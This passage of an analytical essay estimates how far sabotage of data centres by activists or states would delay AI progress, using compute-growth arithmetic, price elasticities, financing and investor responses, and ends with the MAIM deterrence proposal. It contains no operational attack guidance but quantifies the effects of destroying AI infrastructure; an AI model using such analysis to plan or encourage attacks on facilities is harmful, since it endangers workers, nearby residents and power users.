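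The most serious private case so far is in Mesa, Arizona. Prosecutors allege that on 21 June 2026 a 23-year-old man broke into an electricity substation that supplies a nearby data centre and caused an explosion and fire while trying to plant a bomb. They put the damage at $148,000. The man suffered severe burns, called emergency services himself, and went to hospital in critical condition, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* and KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges*.

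A grand jury indicted him in October on charges that include arson, burglary, weapons misconduct and criminal damage, and the county attorney's office announced the indictment on 24 November. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and the court has set his trial for 10 March 2027. Neither outlet reports a motive, so even if the prosecutors are right about what he did, it is not yet clear that he wanted to slow AI. Neither reports an outage at the data centre.

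Other private attackers have barely affected the AI industry. The group that attacked power cables in Berlin in January 2026 gave AI's demand for electricity as one of its reasons, but the attack cut power to tens of thousands of homes.

States have done far more damage than private attackers. The charges that Amazon waived for March alone came to about a thousand times the damage in Mesa. States put whole data centres out of action for weeks or months, and in the Gulf and in Russia they hit several within days. The known private attacks were isolated, and none is known to have shut a working data centre. This is roughly what one would expect, since states have air forces and missile units designed to destroy well-built structures from a distance, and small groups of activists have nothing comparable.

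It isn't always obvious which group an attacker belongs to. On 18 October 2026 someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and the Lithuanian prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. A state that hires local arsonists can deny its part more easily, but it gives up most of the destructive power that made the Gulf strikes so costly.

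Some attacks may be known only to the companies involved. Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, and that existing databases often list such attacks under other headings. A builder who loses a week to vandalism may well keep quiet about it. A delay of months to a frontier model would be harder to hide, because investors would ask why.

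## How much delay a loss of compute would cause

A data centre can be out of service for most of a year without delaying AI development by a year, because other data centres keep running and new ones keep opening. The length of the delay depends on what share of its compute the field loses, how fast new chips arrive, and how much AI research needs them.

No known attack has removed more than a tiny part of the world's AI compute, so nobody has observed the effect of a large loss. In 2025 Barnett and Scher still listed the effectiveness of sabotage as an open question, along with how long a country would need to make AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer, and the delays are shorter than the size of the damage would suggest.

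### How fast the stock of compute grows

Analysts measure AI compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match its performance. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents and the power it needed at over 10 gigawatts. The stock figure is approximate because it comes from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

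The length of the delay depends more on how fast computing capacity is growing than on the total. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of that work, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of six to eight months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that capacity tripled during 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months.

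Growth now seems to be a little slower. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year, compared with roughly six times in 2023. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The nine-month doubling time is for new chips, not the whole stock. But the stock is the sum of past additions, so its growth rate approaches theirs over time. If the stock tripled in 2025 and additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, corresponding to doubling times of 8.5 and 8.8 months. Nine months is a reasonable round number for the near future, though it slightly overstates the delay from an attack because it assumes slower growth and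 therefore slower recovery.

### A single loss

Call the stock of compute just before an attack C, and its doubling time d. Without the attack, the stock after t months would be C × 2^(t/d). Suppose the attack destroys a share s of the stock, once, and later deliveries still arrive on schedule. At every later date the stock is then smaller by the same amount, s × C, so it equals

C × (2^(t/d) − s)

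The lag, L, is the number of months by which this damaged stock trails the old path. To find it, look for the earlier moment at which the undamaged stock was the same size:

2^((t − L)/d) = 2^(t/d) − s

Solving for L gives

L = −d × log₂(1 − s × 2^(−t/d))

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and loses 50 in an attack. Without the attack, it would have had 252 units a year later. Deliveries over the year add 152 units either way, so it has 202 instead. It would have reached 202 units about 2.9 months sooner without the attack.

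With a doubling time of nine months, the formula gives these lags:

| Share of compute lost | Immediately | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| 50% | 9 months | 2.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 5.7 months | 2.0 months |

With the seven-month doubling time from January, the lags are shorter. A 5 per cent loss causes a lag of 16 days at first and 5 days a year later. Over the same year, the lag from a 50 per cent loss falls from 7 months to 1.7 months, and the lag from a 90 per cent loss falls from 23 months to 3.2 months.

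The lag shrinks because an attack can only destroy chips that already exist, and most of the chips that will exist in a year or two haven't been made yet. If the stock doubles every nine months, the industry will add as many chips in the next nine months as it has in use today. The number of missing chips stays the same, but it is a shrinking share of the total. Once the lag is short, it roughly halves each time the stock doubles.

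The figure of 30 months in the table means that the attack leaves the world with as much compute as it had 30 months earlier. The stock returns to its pre-attack size in a little over eight months, because deliveries are far larger now than they were then.

For someone who wants to know how much later a particular model will arrive, a slightly different formula is more useful. If the model needs as much compute as the world would have had T months after the attack, the delay is

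D = d × log₂(1 + s × 2^(−T/d))

A model that needs the compute expected in a year's time would arrive 2.4 months late after a 50 per cent loss and four months late after a 90 per cent loss. Both figures assume that the model's developer keeps its share of the world's compute.

Progress may depend on the total amount of computation ever done rather than the current stock of compute, because researchers learn from all their past experiments and never get back the computing time they lost. In that case, the lag starts at zero, since the attack doesn't erase past results. It peaks after about 13 months, at 2.6 months for a 50 per cent loss and 5.2 months for a 90 per cent loss, and then shrinks. Using total computation instead of the current stock therefore changes when the delay occurs more than how long it is.

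Slower growth in the stock of compute would make more difference. If the stock doubled only every 18 months, a 50 per cent loss would still leave it almost ten months behind where it would otherwise have been a year later, compared with 2.9 months at the current growth rate. Sabotage would therefore cause longer delays if the AI boom had already cooled, but someone worried about the speed of AI would then have less reason to want it.

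### When deliveries stop as well

All of this assumes that new chips keep arriving on time. Export bans, earthquakes, wars and other events can interrupt deliveries, and the effect depends on what happens when they resume.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, loses half, and then receives no new chips for a year. At the end of that year it has 50 units instead of 252, which puts it 21 months behind. If deliveries then resume at the level they would have reached by then, the lag shrinks to about five months after another year, and to less than two months the year after that.

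But if the industry has to restart with the factories it had a year earlier, all its later growth comes a year late. The lag then falls from 21 months to about 15 after another year, and never drops below 12. A lasting setback to production therefore causes a lasting delay, unlike a single loss of finished chips.

The second case probably overstates the delay. A chip shortage raises prices, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand faster than they had planned, and governments might help pay for the expansion. But it takes years to build advanced chip factories and train the people who run them, so production might not return to its old path quickly, however much money is spent.

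### One company's loss

The world's stock of compute may recover quickly while one company struggles. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or doubled about every six months. If OpenAI lost half its compute once and received all later deliveries on schedule, it would be six months behind at first and just over one month behind a year later.

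Such a company could also look elsewhere for replacement chips, since the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies held about 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of these companies rent chips to others. How readily a developer could get them would depend on contracts and prices as much as on the supply of chips.

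There may be less spare compute in future. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic could take up a much larger share of the world's compute over the next few years. By its estimate, the computation used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than the total stock of compute is growing now. Developers can sustain this for a while by running more chips for longer on a single model, but not forever. The closer they get to using all the available compute, the more delay a given loss would cause. Even then, the loss of one company's chips would delay the frontier only until its nearest rival caught up.

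### A simulation of attacks between states

A simulation published in 2026 covers much larger losses of compute in a conflict between the United States and China. It starts with forecasts of each country's compute and a model of how AI software improves as researchers get more compute. It then removes part of a country's compute and measures how much later that country reaches a given level of capability.

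The simulation covers three scales of attack. The smallest reduces either the existing stock of compute or its future supply, the middle one reduces both, and the largest keeps destroying most new compute as it arrives. Overall, the delay is roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) causes a delay of at most three years.

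In the simulation, a one-off loss of even 90 per cent of existing compute causes little delay, which agrees with the simple formula. Losing future supply causes a longer delay if it happens early, but the effect fades as a country accumulates the compute it needs. Early on, however, a government would also have the least evidence that the other side was close to anything dangerous.

Repeated attacks can produce delays of years because they keep the lag from shrinking. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of the existing stock and then 90 per cent of every later delivery, the stock would always be a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, and the lag would stay at 30 months for as long as the attacks continued. To keep it there, the attacker would have to double the amount destroyed every nine months.

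The attacked country can also respond by concentrating its remaining compute. In one simulated case, the government takes nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, and gives it to the leading AI project. This cancels most of the delay from the middle-sized attack. To see why, suppose the project uses a fifth of the country's AI compute before an attack destroys half of the total. Nine-tenths of the remainder is 45 per cent of the original total, more than twice what the project had before. In some of the smaller attacks, the simulated project does better than it would have without an attack.

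These results depend heavily on the assumption that the damaged country wants to keep racing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the case for doing so exaggerates the gains from winning and leaves out much of the danger. That case treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible, partly because each country's behaviour influences the other's.

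If the paper is right, a country that had lost much of its compute might choose to slow down, which would make the delay longer than the simulation suggests. But an attack seems a poor way to persuade a government that its rival isn't racing, so the argument for restraint is probably strongest before anyone has attacked.

The simulation also assumes that investors keep paying for data centres at the planned rate, or that the government pays instead. This assumption matters because a modest fall in growth soon outweighs a large one-off loss. If an attack frightened investors enough to reduce growth from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the stock of compute would be about six months behind schedule after two years, even if the attack had destroyed nothing. Destroying half the stock while investment continues as planned leaves a lag of only 1.1 months by then.

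An attack could even speed up a country's AI development if the government responds by spending more. By the same arithmetic, if a country lost half its compute and its alarmed government then spent enough to triple what remained each year, it would be almost four months ahead of its original schedule within two years. The reaction to an attack could therefore matter more than the damage. Companies in the Gulf have mostly kept building after the attacks there, which gives little reason to expect investors to flee, though those attacks were small compared with the ones in the simulation.

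The model of software progress is also uncertain. It includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. If the feedback is strong, a country can make rapid progress with the compute it has left, but if it is weak, software can make up for less of the lost hardware and the delay could be longer. The range of one to five years depends on a particular set of assumptions, and the actual delay could well fall outside it.

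### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Algorithmic progress can continue after an attack on hardware, which shortens the delay. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every 12 months, however many chips researchers have. Together with chip growth, this doubles effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) about every five months.

Losing half the chips would then set capabilities back by about five months at first, instead of nine. After a year, the setback would be 1.6 months instead of 2.9. The number of chips is the same in both cases, but better methods make up for part of the loss.

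However, researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Losing half the chips would halve the speed of research if chips were the only limit on it, but would hardly slow it if good ideas mattered much more than experiments.

Economists describe the range between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, researchers and compute are substitutes, so a company short of chips can still make a fair amount of progress with more people or more careful thought. If it is below one, they are complements, and extra researchers can do little without chips to run their experiments.

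A standard model shows how much this matters. If research relies equally on people and compute, and the number of people stays the same, a loss of compute slows research by these amounts:

| Elasticity of substitution | 50% of compute lost | 90% of compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 27% slower | 57% slower |
| 1 | 29% slower | 68% slower |
| 0.5 (complements) | 33% slower | 82% slower |

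The elasticity has little effect on the delay if half the compute is lost, but it matters much more for the extreme losses that only a major war could cause.

The best-known attempt to estimate the elasticity is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and researchers are substitutes in the first model and complements in the second. The second model takes into account that the largest AI models have grown, so an experiment at the frontier needs far more compute than it used to.

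The two models differ because they count experiments differently. A company whose compute has grown tenfold can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But if only experiments close to the size of the best current models are informative, and those models have also grown tenfold, the number of useful experiments it can run hasn't changed. Which view is more accurate probably depends on the kind of research. Some ideas work equally well in small and large models, while others work only in small ones or only in large ones.

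The estimates draw on only four companies and about ten years of data, so they are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu also studied the opposite situation, in which automated researchers become abundant while compute stays limited. Their results apply to sabotage only if the same relationship holds when compute suddenly falls.

Epoch AI finds that compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, which suggests that they value additional chips highly compared with additional staff. If compute had a weight of 70 per cent in research rather than 50, losing half the compute would slow research by about 38 per cent at an elasticity of one. But much of the spending on compute pays for serving customers, so its share of expenses overstates how much research depends on it.

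As AI systems do more of the research, a loss of compute would leave a company with fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments, because AI researchers run on chips. Even if labour and compute are good substitutes, the company couldn't make up for lost chips by adding AI researchers, since they need chips too. This would make research more sensitive to sabotage, although a company might get by with a small number of very capable AI researchers.

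A slowdown in research also lasts longer than a shortage of chips, because new deliveries gradually make up for the missing chips, but the missed research still has to be done. In the earlier example, better methods halve the compute needed every 12 months. Suppose also that compute and researchers are complements with an elasticity of 0.5. In the year after losing half its chips, the field would miss about 2.4 months' worth of improvements in methods, and its total lag at the end of that year would be about 2.7 months instead of 1.6.

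### What different attackers could change

A private group that destroyed one in a thousand of the world's AI chips, or about 15,000 H100 equivalents at the January 2026 count, would set the world's stock of compute back by about nine and a half hours. A year later the lag would be less than four hours. No known private attack has come close to this scale. A small group might delay one company's project, but other companies would continue theirs, and the effect on the frontier would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary delays.

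A small state with missiles or drones could cause more delay. If it destroyed 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 750,000 H100 equivalents, the lag would be 20 days at first and about a week after a year. If it only put the same chips out of service for nine months, the lag would shrink from 20 days to about ten as new chips arrived elsewhere, then disappear when the old ones came back, except for any delay from research missed in the meantime. If most of the loss fell on one leading developer, that company could be set back by months, but the frontier would probably be set back by less.

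Only a great power could plausibly delay frontier AI development by a year or more, and it would have to destroy most of a rival's compute and then prevent the rival from replacing it. Even then, the rival could pool its remaining compute and continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and that the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. A government that attacked on this scale would risk nuclear war for a delay of probably a few years at most.

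## How AI firms respond when compute becomes scarce

How long an attack delays AI depends partly on how firms respond. A developer that loses chips can move others from less valuable work, rent or buy replacements, and rebuild. If it expects large profits from having the best model, it has a strong reason to do all of this, because a rival may get ahead while it waits.

Nobody has seen a frontier developer respond to a large attack. But AI companies have been short of compute since at least late 2025 because demand has grown quickly, and their behaviour during that shortage is probably the best guide to what they would do after an attack.

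### Taking chips from less valuable work

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion on training and research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

If a company that splits its chips evenly between R&D and serving users lost a fifth of them, it could keep all its R&D going by cutting service to users by two-fifths. Even after a much larger loss, it could protect the final training run of its next model, because final runs are a small share of R&D compute, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, so a developer that lost chips could cancel experiments and still deliver its next model more or less on time,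 but later models would probably suffer.

Companies have already had to ration compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI limited free users of its video generator, Sora, to six videos a day, and Google put similar limits on an image tool, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes a less visible method, giving users a smaller model unless they ask for a better one.

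In March 2026 OpenAI decided to drop Sora as a product but keep its research team. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app used a lot of compute when all the frontier companies were short of it, and that the decision ended a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. The compute shortage was probably not the only reason for dropping the app, since downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January.

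Developers don't always put training first, though. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited use during peak hours and, according to an unnamed source, scheduled training around those hours to save money. When Anthropic announced its limits, OpenAI said it would double the amount of use it allowed, which shows how quickly a rival will go after customers who can't get enough service. A developer whose infrastructure was sabotaged would probably give up free and experimental products first, but it might delay training before it cut off customers who pay well.

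### Renting from everyone else

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers with the most compute add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, which leaves roughly ten million for everyone else.

If an attack destroyed 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 800,000 H100 equivalents, and the whole loss fell on OpenAI, the company would lose almost half its compute. But it could replace the loss by obtaining about 8 per cent of the compute held by users outside the top five. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, 800,000 H100s would cost about $16.5 billion a year, or a third of the roughly $50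 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

In practice, OpenAI could not get them all quickly. Much of the other compute is used for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and its owners have no plans to rent it out. When SemiAnalysis looked for chips to rent in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left, even for an order of 64. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer, and most of the big new clusters were contracted to AI developers for four or five years. A developer that lost its main cluster that spring could have afforded a replacement but would have had nobody to rent one from, except perhaps a competitor.

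Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of another. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and suspects that the price includes a large premium. So a developer that badly needs chips will pay a rival a great deal for them, and at least one rival was willing to rent them out.

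There is a limit to what AI developers will pay for compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that the company could go bankrupt if demand then fell short. Axios reports that he preferred to lose some customers for a while rather than take that risk. But Anthropic's caution was either brief or limited. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

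A company whose data center is damaged may also have chips on order and nowhere to install them. While chips are scarce, another company will take them. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," as quoted by Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The industry then loses only the chips that the attack destroyed, but the victim also loses its new deliveries to a rival. If the victim was more careful than that rival, the attack has moved compute to a less careful developer.

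However, the rival needs a finished building with electricity before it can use the chips. Even very rich companies have to wait for this. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Microsoft recently lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. If every developer is short of buildings, the spare chips will sit in storage until one of them has room, and the attack will delay the whole industry by more than the loss of the destroyed chips alone would.

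### What a loss does to prices

Losing chips makes compute more expensive for everyone who rents it. The size of the price rise depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which owners offer more compute when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers then use less. After an attack removes a share s of supply, the price has to rise until extra supply and reduced demand together cover the gap. For small losses this gives

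price rise ≈ s / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the elasticity of supply is 0.2 and the elasticity of demand is 0.8, a 5 per cent loss of compute raises its price by about 5 per cent. Owners then supply 1 per cent more compute, for example by running old chips for longer, and buyers use 4 per cent less.

Nobody has measured these elasticities well. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models the future electricity use of AI, assumes a demand elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that compute costs little compared with the value of what people do with it. SemiAnalysis also thinks that demand responds weakly to price for now. It argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. (SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such rentals, so it has some interest in a lively market.)

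The weaker the response of buyers, the more the price rises. For large losses the simple formula gives too small an answer, and the exact version, if both elasticities stay constant, is

new price = old price × (1 − s)^(−1 / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity))

With a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by these amounts:

| Demand elasticity | 5% of compute lost | 20% lost | 50% lost |
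|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 170% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 75% | 470% |

AI companies have recently coped with price rises in the middle of this range. The H100 contract price rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. With elasticities of 0.2 and 0.8, an attacker would have to destroy about 28 per cent of the world's AI compute to raise the price that much. The recent rise happened because customers wanted more compute, and they got more, whereas after an attack they would pay higher prices for less compute. But the rise shows that developers can afford such prices.

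Rents have kept rising since then. Between January and October 2026, they rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The exact numbers deserve some caution because measures of rental prices disagree. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for H100s by one index, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

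A price rise after an attack would benefit the owners of the surviving chips. If demand elasticity is below one, buyers spend more in total on compute after a loss than before it. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 5 per cent loss leaves them spending about 11 per cent more for 2.5 per cent less computing. When Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its main prices by 17 to 21 per cent from October 2026, its shares rose more than 6 per cent overnight, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Higher profits after an attack would also give the owners of the surviving data centres a reason to build more.

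Building more capacity takes time, however, and a shortage of parts can delay or prevent it. In early 2026 memory chips became so expensive that makers of AI servers raised their prices sharply, and SemiAnalysis found that some operators delayed or abandoned new projects as a result, even though rents were rising. Memory may stay scarce through 2027, according to a forecast quoted in The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. While parts are this scarce, extra investment will mostly push up their price. The largest companies have long-term supply agreements, so they would probably get the parts and smaller companies would wait.

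### One destroyed gigawatt a year

AI data centres are so expensive that destroying one might seem crippling. The usual estimate is about $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, including the chips. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at $38 billion up front plus $0.9 billion a year to run the site.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. If an attacker destroyed a one-gigawatt site every year, replacing it would cost about $50 billion, or 7 per cent of that budget (5 per cent at Epoch AI's lower figure). Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $50 billion every three weeks. Between January and October they raised their combined plans for the year by at least $80 billion, enough to replace more than one and a half such sites.

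This comparison understates the loss. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, so one gigawatt was almost a tenth of the total. The owner could order replacements the same day, but it would have to wait for them like other buyers or pay some of those buyers to let it go first.

The four companies also have less money to spare than their budgets suggest. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. An uninsured loss of $50 billion would use up four-fifths of that $62 billion. They could certainly borrow that much once. If they had to do so every year while also building more than ever, the speed of their recovery would depend partly on how much lenders were willing to lend.

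### Chinese developers under export controls

American companies have been short of chips for a year or two. Chinese developers have had more trouble getting chips, and for longer, because the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Export controls have a similar aim to sabotage, and they show what developers do when money can't buy the chips they want.

Export controls seem to have held back China's supply of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, one Huawei AI data centre that uses the company's own chips has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of equipping a data centre at just over $5.6 billion in America and nearly $4.2 billion in China. The Chinese operator would spend 25 per cent less but get far fewer units. Chinese buyers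 have also turned to smugglers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*, a vendor's page that cites Reuters, reports that black-market prices for restricted chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

Scarce compute has a smaller effect on Chinese models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese. If developers with far less compute are only a few months behind, one might conclude that compute matters less than people think and that destroying some of it would achieve little.

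But catching up with the frontier costs less than advancing it. A company at the frontier has many plausible ideas and has to spend heavily to find out which ones work, as Epoch AI points out in its comparison of OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI spends about ten times as much on compute as they do. The followers can see what has worked elsewhere and skip many of the failures. If the leaders lost nine-tenths of their compute, they would have nobody to copy, so the four-month gap probably understates how much a severe shortage would slow the frontier.

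Export controls also reduce every future chip delivery for as long as a government keeps them in place, whereas a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly to have the same effect. But a government can also relax the controls, as the Trump administration did when it allowed sales of the H200 to China.

### Whether lenders and investors would withdraw

The evidence so far suggests that firms would replace most of what they lost. But they need other people's money to do so, and an attack might scare off insurers, lenders or shareholders. If that slowed the growth of compute even modestly, the slowdown could soon delay AI more than the damage itself.

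Lenders matter most to the companies that rent out chips. These companies often sign a long contract with an AI developer and then borrow against it. SemiAnalysis describes this as safe for the lender, because the contract lasts as long as the loan and the rent covers the payments. But if someone destroys the data center, the rent may stop while the debt remains. Lenders worried about this might require more insurance, charge more interest or refuse the loan.

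Higher interest rates would probably not stop companies from building. If a company borrowed the full $38 billion for a gigawatt site and fear of attack added two percentage points to its interest rate, it would pay an extra $760 million a year. That would add about 9 per cent to the total cost of owning such a site, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion a year. Customers have recently accepted much larger increases in rent. If lenders refused to lend at all, projects that depended on loans would stop, and highly indebted companies would suffer first.

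Protecting data centres also costs money. Officials in the UAE have discussed building them underground and installing drone defences next to them, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the *Hindustan Times*. If such measures added 10 per cent to the cost of every new site in the world and budgets stayed the same, companies would build about 9 per cent less each year. If the stock of compute doubles every nine months, it would eventually run about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, and the delay would last as long as the extra costs did.

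People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the main limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute. The Information argues that capital, rather than compute, is becoming the bottleneck. Shareholders have grown nervous. Chittum reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day in October, although revenue from its cloud business had more than doubled. The fall was unrelated to sabotage, but an attack would damage confidence more if investors already doubted that the spending would pay off.

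### Decisions after the Gulf strikes

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the best test so far of whether an attack deters investors. Insurers and lenders rarely publish why they reject projects, so the evidence comes mostly from the companies that build and rent data centres.

Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments in the Middle East, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). OpenAI was to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE and eventually take one gigawatt of it, but in September people familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had still not signed the lease. OpenAI did not comment, so it is unclear whether the war is the reason. Doug Madory, an analyst of internet infrastructure, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz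 and told the newspaper that "if you hit two, you scare the others off".

Amazon and Microsoft, however, both said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft was building another in Abu Dhabi. Haranas reports that Amazon also told customers it was replacing the damaged equipment. Both companies are betting that the war will end and that defending a site in the Gulf may be cheaper than starting again somewhere less convenient.

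Even the projects that stalled may not leave the world with less compute. If OpenAI rents a gigawatt in Texas instead of the UAE, the Gulf loses the investment, but the worldwide total is the same. Moving a project does cause some delay, because the Gulf offered cheap energy, plenty of land and quick permits, but it sets AI back much less than cancelling the project would.

Total spending has risen since the strikes. Amazon planned in January to invest $200 billion in 2026, raised this to $220 billion by July, and confirmed it in October. Fitzgerald quotes the company as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. In the weeks before the September announcement about lost data, Amazon also revealed plans for another $6 billion campus in the United States. The four largest spenders together invested 84 per cent more in the third quarter than a year earlier. The strikes did not prevent this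 increase, though they presumably did not cause it.

First-quarter spending is a weaker test because only one month of the quarter came after the strikes, and companies had ordered most of the equipment long before them. In February, before the strikes, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion that quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion.

Investors could also adapt to the Gulf strikes fairly easily, by treating the danger as regional and building elsewhere. If attackers repeatedly destroyed large data centres in the United States, companies would have fewer safe places to build, and lenders might raise their estimate of the risk everywhere. The response to the Gulf strikes is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to such attacks.

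### How to recognise a real fall in investment

A real fall in spending would have to appear in the world total and last for several quarters. One region's figures don't show whether a project was cancelled or moved elsewhere. A single company's forecast can also mislead, as when Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because its suppliers were late.

Spending can rise just because prices do, so computing capacity has to be checked as well. Memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, up from 52 per cent two years before, so part of the extra money is buying the same parts at a higher price. But capacity has also grown, by a factor of 2.6 in a year according to Epoch AI's November estimate, which is close to what one would have expected without the strikes.

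New commitments would probably fall before spending did. At the end of September Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald, and it can't easily cancel them all. If fear of attack made Google stop ordering, it would still be paying for data centres for years. Fewer new leases and smaller chip orders would therefore be an earlier sign of a pullback than lower spending.

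Even a clear fall in construction might have nothing to do with sabotage, since the AI boom could end by itself. Compute rents would help to distinguish the two causes, because they would fall if customers lost interest in AI but rise if customers still wanted compute and lenders or owners were afraid of new projects. A shortage of parts could also reduce construction and raise rents, as it did for some operators in early 2026, so one would have to check that chips were available and that projects had stopped for lack of insurance or loans. In late 2026 rents, spending and capacity are all rising, as one would expect of an industry that is short of compute and still willing to pay for more.

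## Whether the threat of sabotage would make states hold back

An attack on AI chips causes only a short delay unless the attacker is a great power that keeps attacking. The threat of an attack might delay AI development for longer, because a government that expected a rival to wreck its most ambitious AI project might not start the project for as long as it believed the threat.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this form of deterrence in March 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

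### The reasoning behind MAIM

The proposal is based on states' fear of a rival building superintelligence. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME article that announced the proposal, calls a project close to success a national security emergency for other countries.

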